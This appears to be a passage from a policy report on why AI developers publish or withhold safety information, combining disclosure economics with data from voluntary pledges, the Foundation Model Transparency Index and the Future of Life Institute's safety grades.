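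### What makes a pledge more likely to be kept

| Pledge or scheme | What companies publish | Deadline | Recipient | Public list of participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Model reports, including safety evaluations | No fixed date | The public | Yes | 5 of 16 reported safety evaluations |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework | February 2025 | The public | Yes | 12 of 20 published one |
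| G7 reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire | Set by reporting round | OECD | Yes | 3 of 9 leading developers filed |
| White House accord, 2026 | A roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | The public | Yes | Not yet due |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Known risks and non-sensitive test results | None | A shared repository | Yes | Too early to judge |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Nothing specific | None | None | Disputed | Nothing definite to check |

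Ten companies made both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, so the two sets of pledges can be compared across the same companies. By the end of 2024, five of the ten had reported safety evaluations for their flagship models. By March 2025, eight had published a safety framework: those five plus Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only IBM and Inflection had done neither. The ten companies had less time to write their frameworks than to start reporting evaluations.

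This fits the idea that companies are more likely to keep a pledge to publish a specific document by a specific date. METR's count of frameworks also supports it, because the count stopped rising soon after the deadline. Companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks have generally not published at all, so the deadline seems to have mattered even without a penalty.

But a framework is also easier to publish than test results, because a company can write one without running any tests and it contains no scores that could embarrass the company. The ten companies may have done better on the Seoul promise simply because it was easier to keep. By METR's reading, Cohere and Nvidia left the promised capability thresholds out of their frameworks, so companies may meet a precise requirement for a document by publishing one and doing little else.

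Imprecise wording still causes trouble. In the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, each company could deny having broken its word, and outsiders had no agreed definition to settle the matter. A pledge that defined release as the day the public can first use a model would have prevented at least the argument over whether Gemini's preview counted as a release.

Naming a recipient does not seem to be enough to get companies to report. The OECD receives and publishes the G7 reports, so anyone can see who has filed, yet six of the nine leading developers have not taken part. The published list at least makes it possible to count them. Outsiders can't calculate a similar percentage for the Dumfries principles, because they don't agree on how many companies signed.

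The kind of information may affect disclosure more than a pledge's scope, audience or deadline. One pledge in the 2023 reporting commitment covered both capabilities and safety evaluations, with the same wording on scope, the same audience and no fixed date for either. All sixteen companies disclosed capabilities, and five disclosed safety evaluations. The companies' commercial interests can explain this difference, which can't be due to the pledge's design.

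Only three of the six pledges and schemes have results so far, and they differ in content and membership as well as in the four design features. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of an easier task or the habits of the companies that chose to sign. At most, they show that a precise promise with a date and a list of signatories lets outsiders find out whether companies kept it. The six roadmaps due on December 31 will add a little evidence on whether companies behave differently under such a promise, though a roadmap is another document that a company can write without revealing any test results.

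## Why would a company publish safety information, and why would it stay silent?

In a simple enough market, every company would publish its safety results without any pledge or law, because buyers would think badly of any company that didn't. Economists call this unravelling. It hasn't happened in AI, but each of the theory's assumptions points to a possible reason for a company's silence.

### How silence unravels

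Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted the ones inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyers again and so has the most to gain from misleading them.

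The same reasoning can apply to safety. Suppose that companies' safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, and that each company knows its score and can prove it for free. Buyers value a company at its score if it publishes, and at the average score of all silent companies if it doesn't. If nobody publishes, buyers value every company at 50, so those above 50 gain by publishing. Buyers then lower their estimate for the remaining silent companies to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 publish next, the estimate drops to 12.5, and this continues until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

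Grossman assumed that anyone could check the seller's statement afterwards at no cost. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because the claim isn't specific enough. A developer's statement that its model is safe is also too vague to check. A score on a named test, reported with the test conditions, is more like the diamond's weight, although outsiders often can't rerun the test.

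Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them, as long as buyers can detect that he is withholding something. Milgrom also found that when buyers can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better. Someone with half an hour for Anthropic's 186-page risk report is in much the same position, and depends heavily on what the company put in the summary.

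### Adding a cost of publishing

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied costly disclosure. Suppose that publishing costs a company c points of value, and that a company with score x is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it gets x − c. If it stays silent, buyers group it with all the companies between 0 and x, whose average score is x/2. The two are equal when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

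At a cost of 25, the threshold is 50 and half the companies publish. A company that scores 60 gets 35 by publishing and 25 by staying silent, while a company that scores 40 gets 15 by publishing and 25 by staying silent. Every company that stops publishing raises the average score of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the next company. As a result, each extra point of cost stops another 2% of companies from publishing, until none publish at a cost of 50.

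Companies as a group lose money by publishing. Buyers still value the companies at 50 on average, so if half of them pay 25 to publish, they are left with an average of 37.5. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose.

Jovanovic went further and concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, which is an argument against making disclosure compulsory. He also warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of his model, in particular the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. Another reason to doubt that it applies to AI is that test results about biological weapons matter to millions of people who will never buy anything from the company, and the values in this example exclude them.

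Information can also become less commercially sensitive over time, and firms may then be willing to publish it. In slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that this might explain why firms delay some accounting reports. Google's delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would fit this explanation if the results were most sensitive at launch.

### When some companies have nothing to publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the model in Smith's slides, some managers have no information and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have nothing to disclose.

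Take 100 companies, and suppose that 50 of them have no test results but are just as safe on average as the others. The other 50 have results, can publish them for free, and do so only if they score above a threshold T. Of these 50, T/2 companies fall below the threshold and stay silent, and their average score is also T/2. Buyers therefore value a silent company at

(50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (50 + T/2).

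A company at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this value must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. About 59% of the companies with results publish, which is 29% of all companies. The other 21 companies with results stay silent, as do the 50 without any. Buyers value all 71 at about 41, which is too low for the average untested company and too high for the average company withholding its results.

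Costs and missing results can also occur together. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation that combines them, which produces the last two rows of this table:

| Cost of publishing | Companies with test results | Score above which they publish | Share of all companies that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | All | 20 | 80% |
| 25 | All | 50 | 50% |
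| 0 | Half | 41 | 29% |
| 10 | Half | 52 | 24% |
| 25 | Half | 69 | 16% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since AI companies' real costs don't come on a scale from 0 to 100. But they suggest that missing tests can matter more than the cost of publishing. Starting from the last row, removing the cost would raise publication from 16% to 29%. Getting every company to run the tests, while leaving the cost at 25, would raise it to 50%.

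Bertomeu and colleagues also show that a cost doesn't always prevent unravelling. If the worst possible outcomes are bad enough, buyers may think so poorly of silent companies that even a mediocre company will pay to disclose. AI's worst outcomes are catastrophes, but they would have this effect only if buyers paid less for a model because it might cause one.

### What publishing costs an AI developer

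Companies' public explanations are a limited guide to why they withhold safety information. To explain missing safety reports, Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither explanation included secrets, danger or lawsuits, but these could still have been reasons, since few companies would admit to withholding a safety report for fear of a lawsuit.

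Trade secrets are a common reason for silence in other markets. Smith cites studies which found that firms often redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or times when investors ask. Anthropic's policy on risk reports and the Seoul commitments both allow such secrecy.

The strength of trade secrecy as a reason for silence depends on what competitors could do with the information. Smith notes that a firm has every incentive to disclose good news that doesn't help its rivals, but tends to withhold good news that would help them too. Publishing a low rate of harmful answers mostly benefits the company that achieved it. A full description of the method would let rivals copy it, and evidence that AI could do much of a company's research might prompt them to try the same. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason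 to withhold some methods, but not most safety scores.

Publishing hazardous details could harm the public as well as the company. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants supported sharing the main findings of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. They compared this to reporting software flaws, where disclosure helps people prepare but too much detail helps attackers. They also suggested that a risk model's structure, such as how one step in an attack leads to the next, would often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

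A developer can publish a model's score on a private biology test without publishing the questions. The score could still help an attacker choose a model, but withholding it offers limited protection when attackers can try the models themselves.

Legal liability is harder to avoid, because a published result can become evidence. Suppose a company reports in March that its model can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and in June someone uses the model for that kind of attack. The victims can use the report to argue that the company knew about the danger. Workshop participants were especially concerned about risks that a developer discloses before it has a way to reduce them. They thought that without some protection, developers and others might have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risk.

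This cost falls mainly on companies with bad results, but in the simple model it keeps as many companies silent as a cost that falls on everyone. If publishing cost 25 only for companies that score below 50, half the companies would still publish. Those above 50 would publish even if they had to bear the cost too, and those below 50 would stay silent.

The law can also push companies towards disclosure. Smith notes that managers may publish bad news because they fear lawsuits if they delay. A company that hid a known danger may look worse in court than one that warned people about it. Once a company has a bad result, its lawyers could therefore reasonably advise either publication or silence. A company could avoid this choice by never running the test, although failing to test could itself look negligent.

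The staff time needed to write a safety report is probably the least important deterrent to publishing one. DeepSeek explained how it had scored V4-Pro on 114 programming-contest problems, so it could presumably have written a few pages about safety if it had results it wanted to publish. A shortage of time or money better explains why a developer hasn't run safety tests than why it hasn't published the results. The tests can be slow and expensive, particularly controlled trials with people, and a small developer may have nobody who can design such a trial.

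### Tests that outsiders don't know about

A company can pretend it hasn't run safety tests only while outsiders don't know that it has. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled investors who have some chance of learning whether a firm has received information. As that chance rises, the firm becomes willing to publish worse news, because it is less likely to get away with pretending to have no information.

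Public knowledge that a company has tested a model could put pressure on it to publish the results. For example, once Dan Hendrycks had said that xAI had tested Grok 4, the company could no longer plausibly suggest that it had nothing to report. It published results about a month later, though public criticism may have influenced it more than Hendrycks's statement did. DeepSeek was also reported to have run unpublished tests, but it hasn't released them. If companies had to list the tests they ran, even without the results, readers would at least know which results to ask for.

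A company that publishes only some of its results is harder to detect than one that publishes none. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can cut a bad early period from the record. However long the record is, they can't rule out earlier losses. In Jiang's model the manager sometimes includes early losses that he could have cut, so bad news in a record doesn't prove that the record is complete.

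It is unclear where an AI developer's testing record should begin, because developers can test many versions of a model before releasing one. A company that publishes ten evaluations may have run fifteen. It may also have run each of the ten several times with different prompts and reported only the most reassuring result for each.

### Do buyers punish silence?

Unravelling also requires buyers to consider why a company is silent. Suppose that publishing is free, every company has results, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with companies scoring below x staying silent. Half the buyers assume that a silent company is average and value it at 50. The other half correctly value it at x/2, the average score of the silent companies. The average valuation is then (50 + x/2)/2, which equals x when x is about 33, so about a third of the companies stay silent. If every buyer assumed that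 silent companies were average, half of the companies would stay silent.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when they can't easily tell good AI systems from bad ones. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions, ten on whether an image showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right about 90% of the time and the bad ones about 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

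The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and how much participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine bad systems and could also see the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one.

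| Bad systems out of ten | What participants saw | Extra earnings per ten decisions, compared with names only |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Accuracy label | 36 coins (1.2 more correct answers) |
| Six | Accuracy label | 24 coins (0.8 more) |
| Nine | Accuracy label | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |
| Nine | Accuracy label and data quality | 91 coins (3.0 more) |

The accuracy label had no significant effect on how often people used the AI systems, but it helped them choose better ones. It helped little when nine systems were bad, because three of the four systems labeled as highly accurate were among them. A label that omits an important part of quality can therefore be nearly useless in a poor market, even if it is useful in a fairly good one.

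Participants with full information handed over only 58% of their decisions to AI, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident in their own judgment, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI for other reasons.

Participants without full information, who saw either only the systems' names or the names and the accuracy label, were not suspicious enough for unravelling to work well. Across both groups, they handed over about 60% of decisions when three of the ten systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. They adjusted in the right direction, but a third is far too many when nine of the ten are bad. They also underestimated the number of bad systems when most were bad, and their estimates improved little with experience.

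The experiment tested buyers, so it cannot show what would make developers publish. The researchers simulated the sellers and decided what participants could see, so no seller chose to stay silent. Participants also never saw a silent system next to nine that had published their accuracy, which is the comparison that matters most for unravelling. Prices were fixed, so sellers could not respond to buyers. A more direct test would have people play the developers, give them private test results, and pay them according to how many buyers they attracted.

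Participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right. A company that buys a real model soon learns whether it writes bad code, but may never learn whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that if the hidden defect were a lack of safety, users might underestimate the risk even with full disclosure. But large businesses can employ specialists to read system cards, so they may judge suppliers better than the participants did.

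In practice, a company's silence about safety doesn't seem to put off many users of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most popular on Hugging Face, although the company has published no biological or chemical test results for its flagship model. Most of those users probably don't need such results. Someone choosing a model to summarise invoices gains nothing if it is bad at biology, and would bear only a tiny share of the harm if it helped cause an epidemic. Even rational buyers may therefore put almost no pressure on companies to disclose severe risks.

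### Reasons to publish anyway

Business customers can put some pressure on developers to publish safety information because certain failures harm them directly. A bank wants to know how often a chatbot will break the bank's rules about financial advice, and it may choose another supplier if it can't find out. It has much less reason to ask about biological weapons. This could help explain why the companies that made the White House commitments reported capabilities so much more often than safety evaluations.

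Publishing may also help companies recruit and keep researchers. People at Anthropic and OpenAI criticized xAI over Grok 4, which suggests that at least some researchers care about the practice. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show that a company published to attract staff or that a researcher chose an employer for its model cards. Still, experienced safety researchers have several possible employers, and a company that suppresses their work gives them a reason to leave.

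There is better evidence that early publishers can influence the rules. California made safety frameworks compulsory only after several companies had published their own, so those companies helped shape the law. A legal duty also makes rivals bear similar costs, and Anthropic gave a version of this reason for supporting SB 53. A company could also publish voluntarily hoping to avoid stricter rules, though it would be unlikely to say so.

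Reputation can even lead companies to publish bad news. Smith cites a study of earnings forecasts in which managers published bad news more often than standard disclosure models could explain. They may have wanted investors to see them as forthcoming. Bertomeu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the cost of disclosure varies between firms in ways investors can't see. Investors then can't be sure whether a silent firm has bad news or just high costs. A firm with bad news and low costs may publish because investors would otherwise assume something worse. Bertomeu and colleagues' estimates from earnings forecasts suggest that these costs are high on average and vary widely.

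Anthropic probably makes its favourable results more believable by also publishing bad news about itself, at least to readers who follow safety disclosures closely. It also gives critics and competitors material they don't have about quieter companies. A company will accept this trade only if it expects people to reward it for being candid over several years.

A good reputation can sometimes encourage silence. Theodore To (2005) argues that announcing good news can make a respected person look insecure, because among those with good news, the weakest have the most to gain from announcing it. The paper tests this idea on academics' use of "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses. A leading developer might similarly feel that it would look odd to publish evidence that a minor translation model can't build a bomb. A legal requirement, or publication by a third party,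 would solve this problem because the company would no longer look too eager. The problem is probably small in AI, where companies readily announce good benchmark scores.

### Protecting companies that disclose

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions. For example, a law could prevent victims from using a company's voluntary risk report as evidence of what the company knew, if it reported the danger promptly and in good faith. Jackson and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith reporting, particularly for risks that a developer discloses before it has a fix.

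In the worked example, suppose that liability accounts for 15 of the 25 points a company loses by publishing, and that a safe harbour removes it. The share of companies that publish then rises from 50% to 80% if every company has test results, but only from 16% to 24% if half of them do. A safe harbour would therefore increase publication much less in an industry where many companies haven't run the tests. It might also encourage more testing, if some companies avoid tests for fear that the results would be used against them in court. It is hard to know how many do, since a company with this motive has good reason to hide it.

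The main objection is that a safe harbour could protect companies that deserve to lose in court. A developer might publish a list of dangers, do nothing about them, and then claim protection when one of them hurt somebody. Good faith would have to include taking reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Protecting only the published document would also be safer, because victims could still sue over the harm and prove their case with other evidence. But companies would get less reassurance, because that evidence might include the internal test results behind the report.

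Grossman's work on warranties offers another reason to keep the protection narrow. When buyers can't check quality, a seller can guarantee the product against breakdown, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. Liability for harm works somewhat like a guarantee that the law imposes on every company, since a careless company can expect to pay more. Removing that liability to encourage disclosure would weaken a company's reason to make its models safe. This guarantee is already incomplete for the most severe risks, because the damage could far exceed what any developer could pay.

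A safe harbour also can't protect a company's reputation. Even with complete legal protection, Anthropic would have faced headlines about the contractor exchanges it ran without bioweapon filters, and competitors' salespeople could have mentioned them to customers.

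## Which companies disclose more, and do public rankings change that?

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell AI mainly to other businesses, disclosed the most in the broadest comparison so far, the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the index since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can build many products on.) The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies on safety as a whole, including what they publish. Both rankings have made new information public, but mostly from companies that agreed to answer questions.

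### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage policies and incident reporting. A company gets a point for disclosing enough about an indicator, even if what it discloses is bad, so a high score doesn't mean its models are safe.

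The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to write reports on their main model that addressed all 100 indicators. The researchers then wrote reports for six other companies they considered too important to leave out. They searched public documents by hand and with an AI agent built on Claude. For each company, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on eight. Experts still had to check whether the information it found was relevant.

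Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Every company then had a week to respond, and in many cases this led to long email exchanges and meetings. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage, and AI21's rose by 19, so a company's score depends partly on how much work it puts into the process.

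The final scores averaged 40.69. The table's risks and safeguards column adds up two groups of five indicators, one on the model's risks and one on its built-in safeguards.

| Company | Total, out of 100 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 | Main customers | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Businesses | Company |
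| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Both | Researchers |

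The Stanford centre that runs the index discloses partnerships with Google and IBM. It also publishes the full reports, so anyone can check the scores for favouritism.

### Safety information compared with data and computing

Companies disclosed least about what goes into their models. They earned 27% of the available points for this part of the index, compared with 48% for the other two parts combined. Within that part, they averaged 15% on the properties of their training data and 26% on computing. Several companies have a reason to be secretive about their training data because they are defending copyright lawsuits over it, and Google told the researchers that figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods.

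Companies scored lower on safety than their total of 41, with 32% for risks and 37% for safeguards. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their model could do, but only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of its risks at release. Google probably did not earn the point for risk evaluations because it published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. The companies that signed the White House commitments showed a similar gap between capability and risk evaluations.

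Companies also disclosed less about their safeguards as the questions became harder. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added after the main stage of training, five explained which risks they meant them to address, and three reported how well the safeguards worked. None published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

The companies rank differently if we count only the ten indicators on risks and safeguards. OpenAI rises from seventh place to joint second with Anthropic, while Writer falls from second to sixth. OpenAI's total is low because it earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs.

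Readers can learn little about severe risks even from the narrower score. IBM got all five points for risks, but the results it submitted were seven scores, from 0.81 to 0.87, on matters such as violence, deception and leaks of personal information. Those scores are useful to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but they don't measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. IBM is also one of the Seoul signatories that never published a framework for severe risks.

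### Which kinds of companies disclose more

The table below shows six of the ways Wan and colleagues compared companies. The averages come from the individual scores above. Each average is also given without IBM, because its score is so far from the others.

| Comparison | Average total | Average total without IBM | Average on risks and safeguards, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-focused companies / others | 68 / 29 | 59 / 29 | 6.0 / 2.3 |
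| Open-weight main model / closed | 50 / 35 | 39 / 35 | 3.6 / 3.4 |
| Frontier Model Forum members / others | 38 / 42 | 38 / 35 | 4.6 / 2.8 |
| Signed the EU code, at least in part / did not | 45 / 34 | 38 / 34 | 4.5 / 1.8 |
| Established technology firms / start-ups | 41 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 3.0 / 3.9 |
| Wrote their own report / did not | 54 / 25 | 47 / 25 | 5.0 / 1.7 |

The largest difference in disclosure is between business-focused companies and the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the risk. The previous edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), provides some direct support for this. It reports that some developers said they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were.

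Other developers, however, said they gave customers much better information in private than they could share publicly. A bank that gets this information under a confidentiality agreement has no reason to demand that developers publish it. One company that declined to take part in 2025 argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that serve businesses.

The way companies entered the index also exaggerates the difference. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports. The six companies that the researchers scored without their cooperation all have consumer products, so the index includes no business-focused company that refused to help. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, declined and got no score. If the researchers had scored four such companies anyway, and each got 25, the average for companies that didn't write a report, the business-focused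 average would fall from 68 to about 47. That would still be well above 29, but the gap would be less than half as large.

Chance is harder to rule out with thirteen companies. The four business-focused companies would take the top three places by luck about 1.4% of the time, since ten of the 715 ways to pick four companies include all of the top three. But Wan and colleagues divided the companies in seven ways. If those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this unlikely would be about 9%.

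Cost may also explain part of the pattern, since companies with less expensive models have less to lose by describing how they made them. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million, far less than the frontier developers spend. Consistent with this, the developers whose models probably used the most computing were the most secretive about it. Amazon is the only company of the four that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 39, slightly below Google.

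Developers of open-weight models look more transparent on average only because of IBM and AI21, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, below the average for closed developers. The median score is 32 for open-weight developers and 37 for closed ones. On risks and safeguards, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average one point out of ten. Outsiders can test a model themselves when its weights are released, but they can't learn from the weights what the developer found.

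The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. This is a plausible explanation for the total scores, but it fits the safety scores poorly, since those range from one point for Meta to seven for Anthropic and OpenAI. A simpler explanation for the similar totals is that large developers guard their technical secrets, which loses them points on data, and employ people to write policies, which gains them points on rules for users.

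Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with its AI Act, scored eleven points higher in the 2025 assessment than companies that didn't. Excluding IBM, the difference is four points. The code came out midway through the assessment, and Wan and colleagues doubt that it had influenced the scores yet.

Company size seems to make very little difference to disclosure. The paper reports average scores of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but the individual scores it lists average 41 and 40. The 46.4 figure matches the established firms' average without xAI, which the paper puts in that group.

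Whether a company cooperates with the index has a clearer effect on its score than its size does. Companies that wrote their own reports scored twice as high as those that did not, partly because they could reveal things no outsider could have found. But they also scored somewhat higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on public material such as code, terms of use and change logs. Companies that cooperate with the index therefore seem to be a little more open in general.

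A company's score also depends on which of its models the index covers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models got 31 of 42 points, or 74%, and shared third place. In the Stanford index, OpenAI got 35% for o3, a closed model. The two sets of questions differ too much to compare the scores directly, but a company can be fairly open about one model and secretive about another.

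### Did the index make companies disclose more?

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies from public sources, and they averaged 37 out of 100. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped the comparison would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. By May 2024 the average had risen to 58 on the same 100 indicators.

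Much of the rise came from a change in method, as the researchers now asked companies to write reports that could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen developers did so, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been 14.2 points lower, at about 44. AI21 published its first model card for its Jurassic-2 model during the process, and Writer disclosed that training its model had produced 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. The index therefore led companies to publish new information, at least while the researchers were asking for it.

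Some of the new disclosures contained little information. Scores for how companies treat the workers who label training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several developers got credit for explaining that they used no outside workers. The score for the other developers was 36%.

It is less clear that being ranked in 2023 itself led developers to disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues looked for such an effect using a comparison from face recognition research. Researchers reported in 2018 that systems from three companies worked much less well for some groups of people than for others. When one of those researchers repeated the test with a different colleague, the three companies had narrowed the gap considerably, while two companies left out of the first study still had large gaps. This suggests that the first test prompted the improvement. In the transparency index, by contrast,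 the eight developers scored in both editions did only about one point better in 2024 than the six newcomers.

That isn't conclusive, because the newcomers had chosen to take part and could already see how the index worked. Four of them also had open-weight models, which tended to score higher that year. Interviews may reveal more about companies' motives. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of a similar ranking, which covered privacy and free expression at 26 technology companies. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed people from 11 of the companies and from 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

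The average then fell from 58 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline because the researchers changed most of the indicators. They kept nine of the 100, revised 36 and replaced 55, making several stricter. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

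The change in which companies were included had an even larger effect. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only six points, from 55 to 49. Some of their individual scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

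Six companies have been in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

AI21 accounts for most of the lasting gain. The other five, all large developers, averaged 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025. The 2025 indicators were stricter, so that year's 38 may represent somewhat more disclosure than the 38 in 2023.

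Over the three editions, the two lowest scorers of 2023 gained the most and the two highest lost the most. This could mean that a bad ranking pushes companies to improve and a good one lets them relax. But extreme scores also tend to move towards the average on their own, and six companies are not much evidence for either explanation.

Some companies withdrew information they used to provide, which stricter scoring can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't disclose its provider in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 described the kinds of requests the model should refuse, but Meta published neither a technical report nor a similar description for Llama 4.

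More worrying for the index, fewer companies now cooperate with it. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report. The share fell to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and all seven that agreed had written one before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. If the index works mainly by asking companies for information, it will achieve less as more of them refuse.

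Wan and colleagues credit the 2025 index with prompting some companies to disclose how they protect their model weights. Eight of the thirteen companies in the index did so, whereas the earlier study of the White House commitments had found that eleven of sixteen had published nothing on the subject. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by the end of July.

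### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected evidence, and seven outside experts read it and graded companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

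| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Information sharing, Winter 2025 | Information sharing, Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | A- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | B | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D | Yes |
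| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D+ | D | No |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | C | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | C- | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | D- | No |

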